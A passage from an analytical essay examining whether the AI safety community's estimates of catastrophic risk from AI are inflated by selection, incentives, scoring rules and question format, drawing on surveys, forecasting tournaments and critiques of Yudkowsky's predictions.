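Less extreme assumptions are more informative. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the survey's 51% would correspond to 34% of the field. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they work at companies that discourage talking about the risk, the true figure would be 68%. Differences in response rates could thus change the headline figure considerably, but even in the first case, about a third of the field would put the risk at 10% or more.

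For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reduce any tilt and to measure it. They offered $50, described the subject only as the future of AI progress and compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and women 66% as common. Only 10% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a long-standing interest can't have dominated the sample. (Those who had thought more about AI risk did give higher estimates, which could reflect either selection or learning.)

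These checks cover traits that researchers can look up, such as employer and citation count. They can't rule out that worried and relaxed people with the same job and citation count replied at different rates. Results can also vary between surveys. A 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang, with a 20% response rate, found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys.

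The direct way to test for this selection is to go back to people who didn't reply. Müller and Bostrom pressed a sample of 28 by personal email, and three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues who had already replied, the opposite of what critics would predict, but two people are too few to settle the question.

According to Portfolio, the latest survey's authors think it also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers know the newest systems best and have the most reason to be optimistic about them, so it is hard to guess which way their absence moves the result.

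### Who leaves

Selection continues after people join. In the model of the top tenth, suppose that the less worried half of the community gradually leaves over the years, because the work seems less urgent to them or they tire of being more moderate than their colleagues. Those who remain are the top twentieth of the original population. Their odds are 17 times the population's instead of 11 times, and their average estimate has risen from about 10% to about 15%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared.

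A rise in a community's average risk estimate is therefore weak evidence that its members have learned something alarming. A fall can be just as misleading. If the more worried half had left instead, because they were exhausted or wanted to campaign elsewhere, the remaining members' average would have dropped to about 7%.

Surveys of a community also miss people who left because they changed their minds. Suppose a hundred people join, and after five years of study thirty of them conclude that the risk is small and move on to other work. A survey of the remaining seventy will find near-unanimous concern and miss the thirty, whose change of mind may be the most informative thing about the group. The opposite can happen at AI companies. If employees resign because they come to see the technology as too dangerous, a survey of current staff will understate how much building AI worries the people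 who do it.

To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow everyone who joined in a given year, including those who later left, and keep asking them for their estimates. They would need to do this for both the safety community and the companies, because departures could raise the average level of concern in the first and lower it in the second.

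## Incentives, signalling and question format

Selection can raise a community's average estimate of AI risk without changing any member's mind. Critics also describe pressures that could change what members believe, or at least what they say, after they join. Most of these pressures have a counterpart that lowers estimates.

### Who gains from a high estimate

People who work on AI safety have jobs because others believe AI is dangerous. If the risk turned out to be negligible, they would lose their grants and much of their standing. That gives them a motive to see danger, whether or not they are aware of it.

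In an online debate about the results of the persuasion tournament, one commenter objected that incentives could also lead people to understate AI risk. Developers earn more money and public admiration if AI looks like a fantastic technology rather than a threat to humanity, so they have a motive to play the risk down. The same argument about incentives could also be made about nuclear war or climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning exists and may explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but wanted further evidence. That seems fair, because if critics can use incentives to explain a bias in either direction, they need independent evidence of how strong the pressure is on each side.

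Evidence of how much incentives affect estimates of AI risk is scarce. Some participants in the debate pointed out that AI safety is a poor career choice for anyone who wants to be rich and famous, and that many people in the field have skills other employers want, so they don't need the risk to be high to stay employed. Status is harder to dismiss as a motive, since a researcher can't easily take a reputation in AI safety to another field. But these are guesses about how strong the motives are, and nobody in the debate had measured their effect on estimates.

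Tracking people who change employers could help show whether incentives affect estimates of AI risk. Someone who moves from an AI company to a safety organisation keeps the same knowledge but has different incentives. If such people's estimates tend to rise after the move, incentives or new colleagues are probably responsible. If the estimates rose before the move, it is more likely that people moved because they had come to believe the risk was higher.

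Safety researchers have a financial motive to say the risk is large enough to be worth working on, but 5% serves that purpose about as well as 50%. Near-certainty of catastrophe would even weaken the case for funding their research, because donors want to pay for work that might succeed. So money might help explain why few members of the community put the risk at 0.1%, but it hardly explains why someone says 50% instead of 10%. Developers' motives are mixed too, since a company might gain from a reputation for building something powerful enough to be dangerous.

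### What a number signals

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. It seems to have limits, since a comparatively low figure doesn't appear to disqualify people from leading positions. In the survey of safety leaders, a quarter gave 14% or less, and the lowest answer was 5%.

An estimate of 14% is low only by the community's standards. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. The same number can signal optimism to one audience and alarm to another, so whether the pressure raises or lowers a person's stated estimate depends on whom they want to impress.

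Outside the community, a high estimate can make a person look foolish. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) discusses the idea that people hide their worries to avoid looking scared. It draws on a 1968 experiment in which John Darley and Bibb Latané piped white smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it.

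If worries about AI work the same way, people will understate them in public. One participant in the persuasion tournament, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had reported lower estimates than they believed. The tournament's background material mentioned Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, and the participant thought many forecasters took this as the extreme pessimist's view and didn't want to look even crazier.

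Grace is cautious about what the smoke experiment shows. Students who stayed in the room said they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and none admitted to hiding their fear. People may also judge danger better in groups and overreact when alone. Grace also describes the opposite pressure. Once a worry becomes a mark of belonging to one political camp, its members win approval for expressing it and feel embarrassed if they express it too quietly.

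She tentatively concludes that the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger overall than the pressures in favour of it. But she is writing about how readily people take precautions in front of others, not about the probabilities they give in surveys. Her conclusion also concerns society as a whole, and approval for worrying may well be stronger inside the AI safety community. Researchers could test this by asking members for their estimates twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names.

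### The search for arguments

The community's web forums contain many more arguments that advanced AI will be hard to control than arguments that it will be easy. Critics suspect that this is because people who expect catastrophe spend more time looking for its possible causes than for reasons for reassurance.

A common reply is that people can also find more arguments for a round Earth than for a flat one, because the Earth is round. Critics answer that this comparison is too favourable to the community. They say that many kinds of observation confirm the Earth's shape, while the case for an AI catastrophe relies much more on theory, and clever people can find theoretical arguments for many things.

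Suppose that members spend 900 hours looking for reasons to expect a catastrophe and find 18. They spend 100 hours looking for reasons to expect safety and find 4. A reader sees 18 arguments for catastrophe and only 4 for safety, but members found one every 50 hours in the first search and one every 25 in the second. With equal effort, they might have found more arguments for safety than for catastrophe. If the 100 hours had produced only one argument for safety, the first search would have been twice as productive as the second, and the lopsided list would reflect the evidence.

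Nobody has recorded how many hours people have spent looking for arguments on each side. Even if someone had, comparing the results per hour would favour the shorter search, because people tend to find the easiest arguments first. A better test would be to pay capable people to spend a year looking for reasons to think AI will be safe, and then ask both sides how strong those reasons are.

The published list may also omit some arguments for danger. Some members of the community think that the most convincing arguments would explain how to build a dangerous system, and that people who know them therefore keep quiet. Outsiders can't check this claim, and it would be unwise to raise a risk estimate because of arguments that nobody will share. But if the claim is true, the public arguments could understate the danger.

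### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

How people score and request forecasts might push estimates up in ways that are harder to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about scoring on the two forecasters described earlier, one who is exact and one who exaggerates and never goes below 1%. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart depends on the scoring rule.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Call the exaggerator's lowest possible forecast ε, which here is 0.01. The calculation then has three steps:

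1. Only a fraction ε of all events has a true probability below ε, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred.
2. On those events, the exaggerator's expected loss under the logarithmic score is proportional to ε. Averaged over all events, it is proportional to ε², or about one part in ten thousand.
3. Luck moves each score far more than that, and the effect of luck on an average of *N* scores shrinks only with the square root of *N*. To make it smaller than ε², *N* has to be about 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million.

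Under the Brier score, the average loss is proportional to ε³, so *N* has to be about 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion.

These numbers are large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score. That is still far more than any person will answer, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary track record can't rule out this habit.

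A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probabilities are about one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening. Such a test could expose a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but a forecaster who passed it might still exaggerate the risk from AI.

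Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring penalises underestimates severely. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later success can offset. They conclude that a forecaster who knows the probability only roughly should rationally report the higher end of the range.

The table compares two errors of four powers of ten, one in each direction. The losses are averages per question, relative to a perfect forecast:

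| True probability | Forecast | Loss under the logarithmic score | Loss under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.082 | 0.0001 |

The lopsided penalty comes from the logarithmic score, which penalizes the underestimate about eight times as heavily as the overestimate. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

Even under that rule, exaggerating the risk worsens a forecaster's score on average. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% can expect to lose 0.008 points by reporting 0.1% and 0.015 by reporting 1%. The heavy penalty for a low forecast would apply too rarely to justify reporting a higher one. A forecaster who by temperament dreads a single humiliating miss might still round up.

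Narayanan and Kapoor make the point more carefully in a footnote. A forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting their mean, though the median might be closer to what we intuitively call the forecaster's belief. Suppose 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% seem equally plausible. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. If each figure is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is also about 3.4%, so reporting the mean does not exaggerate the risk.

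### Forecasts that nobody scores

Nobody will ever score most estimates of p(doom). People give them in interviews, surveys and online posts, and if extinction happens, no one will be left to penalize those who thought it unlikely. The penalties in the table therefore can't influence these estimates directly. At most, forecasters who learned to avoid very low numbers on scored questions might also avoid them here.

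A track record of extinction forecasts also cannot show that the risk was underestimated, because a forecaster who puts it at zero every year will have a perfect record whenever anyone is alive to check.

The persuasion tournament tried to avoid the problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. This gives them a reason to move towards what they expect others to say, whether high or low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, those best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Careful forecasters may see less danger, but people also often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so that assumption would have helped those whose own estimates were low.

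Karger and colleagues report a pattern that supports the critics more directly. Participants who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when being wrong would not embarrass them.

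That may be part of the explanation. But the same pattern would appear if worried participants expected dangerous AI to arrive only after several decades, since they would then have good reason to give low figures for the near future and high ones for 2100. The sceptics were just as safe from embarrassment on the long-range questions, so they were equally free to lower their estimates.

### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

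The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and the results depended heavily on the answer format. The median estimate for extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

Percentages may encourage high answers because they make a given risk feel smaller. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see a 5% chance as less likely or less risky than a chance of 1 in 20. Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage but 1 in a million when asked for a "1 in X" chance. Most everyday percentages also lie between 1 and 99, so an answer such as 0.0001% doesn't come naturally.

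But the organisers also showed people examples with the "1 in X" format: 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Two of these three probabilities are tiny and may have pulled the answers down. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one reader proposed separating the effect of the format from that of the examples by showing one group the tiny probabilities as percentages and another group everyday chances as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

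The two medians are so far apart that at least one must differ from the well-founded estimate by a factor of almost 1,000, but the experiment doesn't show which one. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction is less likely than a random newborn becoming president, which few people would defend after thinking about it. But for anyone whose considered view is well below 1%, the percentage format probably pushes the answer up, and almost all published values of p(doom) are percentages.

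An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected question format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the tournament's experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would still be less susceptible than the public. Their median estimates for extinction from AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the gap between them would nearly disappear.

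No one has run that experiment on experts, but other changes of format do affect their answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), AI Impacts' first survey of AI authors, asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability that the event would happen by a given year. Consistent people would give matching answers to the two questions, but the survey found framing effects in all its prediction questions. Because these questions were about dates, the results don't show how much format changes experts' estimates of extinction risk.

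The tournament's background material on AI also showed participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One commenter suspected that this kept the experts' median, which ended up at 3%, close to 5%. The participant who had given 22% thought that the same material discouraged high answers. Both could be right about different people, since an anchor pulls both lower and higher answers towards it.

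A reluctance to write anything below 1% can't explain the AI safety community's highest figures. None of the 59 safety leaders gave less than 5%, so all their answers were well within the range where percentages feel natural. If this reluctance distorts any answers, it should mostly affect those of people who think the risk is tiny, and correcting for it would widen the gap between them and the community.

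*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Safety researchers think about AI catastrophe every day. If the true risk is very small, they would be prone to give it too much weight, while an official who has never considered the question would be prone to treat it as zero.

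### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, but they leave them aside mainly because they put the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. This reflects their view that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden people and companies who could fairly ask for a better justification than a guess. If someone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want to examine those just as closely.

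Someone can accept this principle and still think the community underestimates the risk. A court that acquits a defendant for lack of evidence hasn't found the defendant innocent. Similarly, a government might decide that the evidence for a 10% risk is too weak to justify a ban, even though the well-founded estimate is 20%.

Those who disagree with the principle point to the costs of doing too little. Suppose a government wants to minimise its expected losses, and an unnecessary restriction would cost *C* while failing to prevent a catastrophe would cost *M*. It should then restrict AI whenever the probability that the restriction is needed exceeds

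*C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a missed catastrophe is nine times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, the probability threshold for restriction is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two officials who agree that the probability is 5% can therefore disagree about the policy without either misjudging the risk.

Forecasting researchers have had a similar argument about which mistakes to tolerate. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied to critics led by Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events. They explain that superforecasting researchers try to predict as many events as possible while keeping false alarms low. Taleb and his co-authors want warnings of threats to whole systems, even if that means many false alarms. Tetlock and his colleagues regard the two programmes as complementary. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast may be worth having, but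 its owner shouldn't conclude from each alarm that there is probably a fire.

Precaution can also backfire. A society that blocks every technology with a conceivable catastrophic risk might block one that it later needs to survive another threat. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The reader who replied that uncertainty applies in both directions thought this uncertainty should also make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident in that claim. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high.

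## Selection for early insight

Defenders of the AI safety community can agree with critics that its members select themselves and still disagree about what sets them apart. On their account, it took good judgement to worry about human-level AI when most researchers thought it too remote to discuss. The argument runs:

1. Members of the community took powerful AI seriously before most other people did.
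2. Events have since borne them out.
3. They were early because they judge evidence better than other people, and not just because they worry more easily.
4. People who judged AI's progress well also judge its dangers well.
5. So the community's estimate of AI risk deserves more trust than outsiders' lower estimates, and it is the outsiders who err, by underestimating the risk.

Line 3 describes selection on skill, in which people join or stay in a group because they judge the evidence better than others do. The critics' argument relies on selection on belief instead.

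If the first four lines are true, outsiders underestimate the risk. Suppose the community says 25% and outsiders say 1%. These are odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 99, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is odds of about 1 to 17, or 5.5%. If the community is closer to the well-founded estimate, that estimate must be above 5.5%, so the outsiders are too low. But if the well-founded estimate is 10%, the community is too high. The defenders could therefore be right about lines 1 to 4, and the critics could still be right that the community overestimates the risk.

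### What members of the community saw early

The best-known example is the progress of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who was then directing Open Philanthropy's grants, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In May 2020, just after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks would keep becoming more capable as developers made them larger. Developers have kept making them larger since then, with great success.

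The other common example is COVID-19. At the end of February 2020, about two weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, the blogger Jacob Falkovich told his readers to prepare for it. He thought people were staying calm mainly because everyone around them was, so he called his essay *Seeing the Smoke*, after Darley and Latané's experiment. Superforecasters did worse. In *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (April 2020), Scott Alexander recalls that on 20 February they gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the count passed 200,000 by then.

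These cases support line 1 fairly well, but line 3 less well. Karnofsky's 10% was not a bold figure at the time. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years. Karnofsky stood out because he thought 10% was enough to justify spending money. Alexander similarly argues that people could have prepared for the pandemic in February without predicting it, because a 10% chance of such a disaster is reason enough to prepare. Acting quickly on a modest probability may be wise, but it doesn't show that someone's probabilities are better than other people's.

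AI developers also deserve credit for early insight into scaling. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020 by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, showed that a language model's errors fall at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power. Some of these researchers worried about safety and later helped found Anthropic, but they were also building the systems. If early insight into scaling makes people trustworthy about risk, it makes AI developers trustworthy too, and many of them think the risk is small.

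### Yudkowsky's failed predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's most influential early writer, did not expect progress to come from scale. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) collects this and other predictions that Garfinkel considers wrong or overconfident. Garfinkel wrote it after Yudkowsky had begun to say that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) was virtually certain to kill everyone, and he thought newcomers were giving this claim too much weight.

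| Date | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology will probably arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own small team will build an AI that surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power will find a key insight, and their AI will then rapidly improve itself | Very likely wrong |
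| Early 2010s | The chance of catastrophe is around 50% | The arguments had important gaps |
| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice are a strong reason to expect dangerous AI | Later critics showed that they imply little |

Garfinkel's sixth complaint is that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account.

The 2008 prediction comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. Garfinkel says Hanson's side fits the past decade of AI better. But Hanson also praised a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

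Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked the examples and that a balanced list would look better for Yudkowsky. He put the chance that he would want to correct something in the post at about 50%. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999 and has since disowned his early work. The predictions are still part of his record, but disowning them is some evidence that he has learned from them. The last three rows remain in dispute because some safety researchers still expect sudden jumps in AI's abilities. Garfinkel himself takes AI risk seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

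The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied beneath the post that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Most people made no predictions about AI in 2001, so they have no embarrassing ones on record. Readers who trust only people with clean records will end up trusting those who said little or repeated what everyone else thought. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that pioneers mainly help others decide which ideas to take seriously, so their exact probabilities matter less.

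Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities. This seems right, and it is a problem for line 4. Another commenter showed how much the probabilities can matter. If the probability of extinction from AI were 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity would make a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If it were 50%, the same work would make a lasting difference in half of them. A donor choosing between the two causes needs more than the advice that both deserve to be taken seriously.

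Ngo also thought that effective altruists' shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence about Yudkowsky than anything on Garfinkel's list. But Yudkowsky's writings drew many of them to the subject. Their agreement with him is partly a result of his influence, so it provides little independent confirmation of his judgement.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose there are 1,000 possible dangers, of which 10 are real. A choosy group and a jumpy group each warn about 8 of the 10. The choosy group also raises 20 false alarms, and the jumpy group raises 300:

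| Group | Real dangers it warns about | False alarms | Share of its warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosy | 8 of 10 | 20 | 29% |
| Jumpy | 8 of 10 | 300 | 2.6% |

Both groups foresaw 80% of the disasters that happened, so someone who looks only at those disasters can't tell the groups apart. But a warning from the choosy group is eleven times as likely to be right as one from the other group.

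Whether either group overestimates danger depends on how much probability it gives its warnings. Suppose both say 25%, the median answer of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, for every danger on their lists. The choosy group is then slightly too low, since 29% of its warnings are right. The jumpy group's odds are too high by a factor of about 12. (Even the jumpy group's warnings contain some information. Before any warning, the chance that a given danger is real is 1%, and a warning from this group raises it to 2.6%.)

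A reader who thinks the AI safety community is equally likely to be choosy or jumpy should stay at 50% after learning that it was right about COVID-19, because both kinds of group catch real dangers equally often. A false alarm is much more informative if the reader finds it by picking at random a possible danger that turned out to be harmless and checking whether the community warned about it. The jumpy group warned about 30% of the harmless cases and the choosy group about 2%, so one false alarm found this way should make the reader 94% sure that the community is jumpy.

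Garfinkel went looking for Yudkowsky's misses, so he did not find them this way. The choosy group has 20 false alarms, so a determined critic could find half a dozen in either group. His list is therefore weak evidence of how often Yudkowsky raises false alarms, as an admirer's list of successes would be.

To settle the question, someone would have to list possible dangers without knowing what the community had said about them, then look up which ones it had warned about and how urgently. Nanotechnology would presumably count as a false alarm, at least by its 2010 deadline. AI itself can't be counted as a correct warning or a false alarm yet, because the dispute is about whether it is a real danger.

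### Forecasters who called extreme events

Economists make so many forecasts that researchers can count their misses as well as their hits. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They built a mathematical model of forecasting and compared it with two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

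In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, with six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Denrell also described an economist who correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to stay low. The economist credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds of the survey.

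The likely cause is overreaction. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the available information seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a single signal predict them often (this is how Fang explains it in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*). A small model shows the size of the effect. Let the change in inflation follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and let every forecaster see a signal that equals the true change plus an equal amount of noise. The best forecast is half the signal. Someone who overreacts reports all of it:

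| Forecaster | Typical error | Share of changes above +2 called in advance | Share of forecasts above +2 that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports half the signal | 0.71 | 6% | 61% |
| Reports the whole signal | 1.00 | 64% | 18% |

A prize for predicting surges in inflation would almost always go to the worse forecaster.

Judging forecasters only after a disaster can similarly make exaggerated forecasts look better than accurate ones. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable. One forecaster made the best possible prediction every time, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that prediction. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the best forecaster. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the best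 forecaster. If those outcomes were disasters, people who judged forecasters by disasters alone would admire the extremist. Lerch and colleagues note that after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, people attributed superior ability to the economists who had predicted it.

They recommend sorting cases by the forecast rather than the outcome. For the safety community, this means taking every danger its members gave about a 20% chance and checking whether about a fifth of them materialized.

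Neither study shows that bold forecasters overestimate danger. The simulated extremist's forecasts are too high on average because Lerch and colleagues designed them that way. An economist who overreacts to signals predicts too many collapses in inflation as well as too many surges, and so makes larger errors in both directions. Critics who say the safety community overestimates AI risk would need to show that its members overreact to alarming news but not to reassuring news.

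It is also unclear how far results about inflation carry over to AI. Denrell contrasts sprinting, where the winner must be fast, with trading shares, where luck matters so much that unskilled people can get rich. He thinks even two successful bold predictions, such as those about scaling and COVID-19, are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. But a correct prediction counts for more when the forecaster's reasons also turn out to be right. Strong sales of expensive jeans are weaker support for a forecast than the measured trends behind Branwen's case for scaling, which continued after he wrote.

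### Whether members change their minds

Another way to tell skill from prior worry is to track individual members' estimates as they learn more. If members joined because they were already worried, their estimates should have been about as high when they joined as they are now. If they joined because they judge evidence well, their initial estimates should have varied more and then moved with the evidence, down as well as up.

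Some well-known members changed their minds. Karnofsky published a long and fairly dismissive critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, came to take the risk seriously over the following years, and then wrote about why he had been wrong. His current estimate therefore can't simply be the one he held when he joined the community.

Yudkowsky's own case is harder to interpret. He first wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible because he thought it was the only protection against nanotechnology. Later he decided that superintelligence was itself the danger. He really did change his mind about AI, but both before and after the change he expected a new technology to destroy humanity soon. A critic could see him as someone with a standing expectation of doom who found a new reason for it.

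A handful of famous conversions can't show what is typical. For that, researchers need to question many people, ideally more than once.

### What Field's survey adds

Field tested whether people who know more about AI safety worry more. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Many knew little about safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.)

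The respondents who were least concerned about catastrophe also knew the fewest safety concepts. Of those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

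If that is right, outsiders give low estimates partly because they lack information, which helps the defenders' case. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so selection on belief would produce the same pattern. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

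In the same data, the worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. A critic could therefore say that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, and the data would support this as well as they support the claim that people dismiss the danger because they haven't read about it. Members of the safety community also coined much of the vocabulary in the test. Knowing a community's terms shows contact with its ideas, and believers in almost any doctrine know its terms better than unbelievers do.

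Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to the test of changing minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short text and rated the statements again. Chance decided which of four texts each person got:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about other technologies
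- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* news article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline

Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. On average they became slightly more concerned about catastrophe, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had no clearly greater effect than the news article.

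If the arguments for AI risk rarely change an expert's mind, the people who accept them were probably inclined to do so beforehand. Karger and colleagues' tournament also suggests this, since four months of debate moved neither side much. This doesn't show whether the arguments are good, even though it seems to favor the critics. People would keep their views whether they were ignoring good arguments or rightly resisting bad ones.

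The experiment was also too small to find anything but a large effect. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing only the ratings people gave after reading would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after reading makes the comparison more sensitive, but few people revise a considered opinion by nearly that much after five minutes of reading. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply and that nobody checked whether opinions shifted later.

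A more informative experiment would be to pay machine-learning researchers with no settled view on AI risk to spend several weeks studying it. Some would study the best case for danger and others the best case for safety, and everyone would then read the opposite case. If most of them ended up with similar estimates whichever case they read first, the arguments would be determining their estimates. If they stayed near their starting points, the main influence would be what they believed beforehand.

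### A comparison with philosophers of religion

The same puzzle arises in the philosophy of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 72% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers in general. The specialists may understand the arguments best and find them convincing, or religious people may be more likely to choose the subject.

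In *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about their background and motives and how their beliefs had changed. Some had moved towards faith and others away from it, and she concluded that upbringing and education influence the views that philosophers in the field defend. So the specialists' 72% rate of belief at least partly reflects who entered the field, even though some of them changed their minds.

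Comparing the number of people who changed their minds in each direction can mislead if the groups started at different sizes. Suppose 80 believers and 20 unbelievers study the philosophy of religion, and a tenth of each group changes sides. Eight people lose their faith and two find it. The arguments persuaded both groups equally often, but someone who counted only the converts would conclude that they favour atheism by four to one.

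The same correction applies to AI safety. If 90 worried people and 10 relaxed people study the subject, and six of the worried people relax while four of the relaxed people become worried, then most of those who change their minds become less worried. But only 7% of the worried people change their minds, compared with 40% of the relaxed people, so the arguments for danger are more persuasive. Researchers would need to record everyone's estimate at the start, because people often misremember what they used to think.

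Even a complete record of this kind would show only that the arguments persuade people, which false arguments can also do. To find out whether people who changed their minds moved closer to the truth, researchers need questions with known answers. Philosophers of religion have no such questions, but some forecasts about AI can already be checked against what happened.

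## What resolved forecasts show about direction

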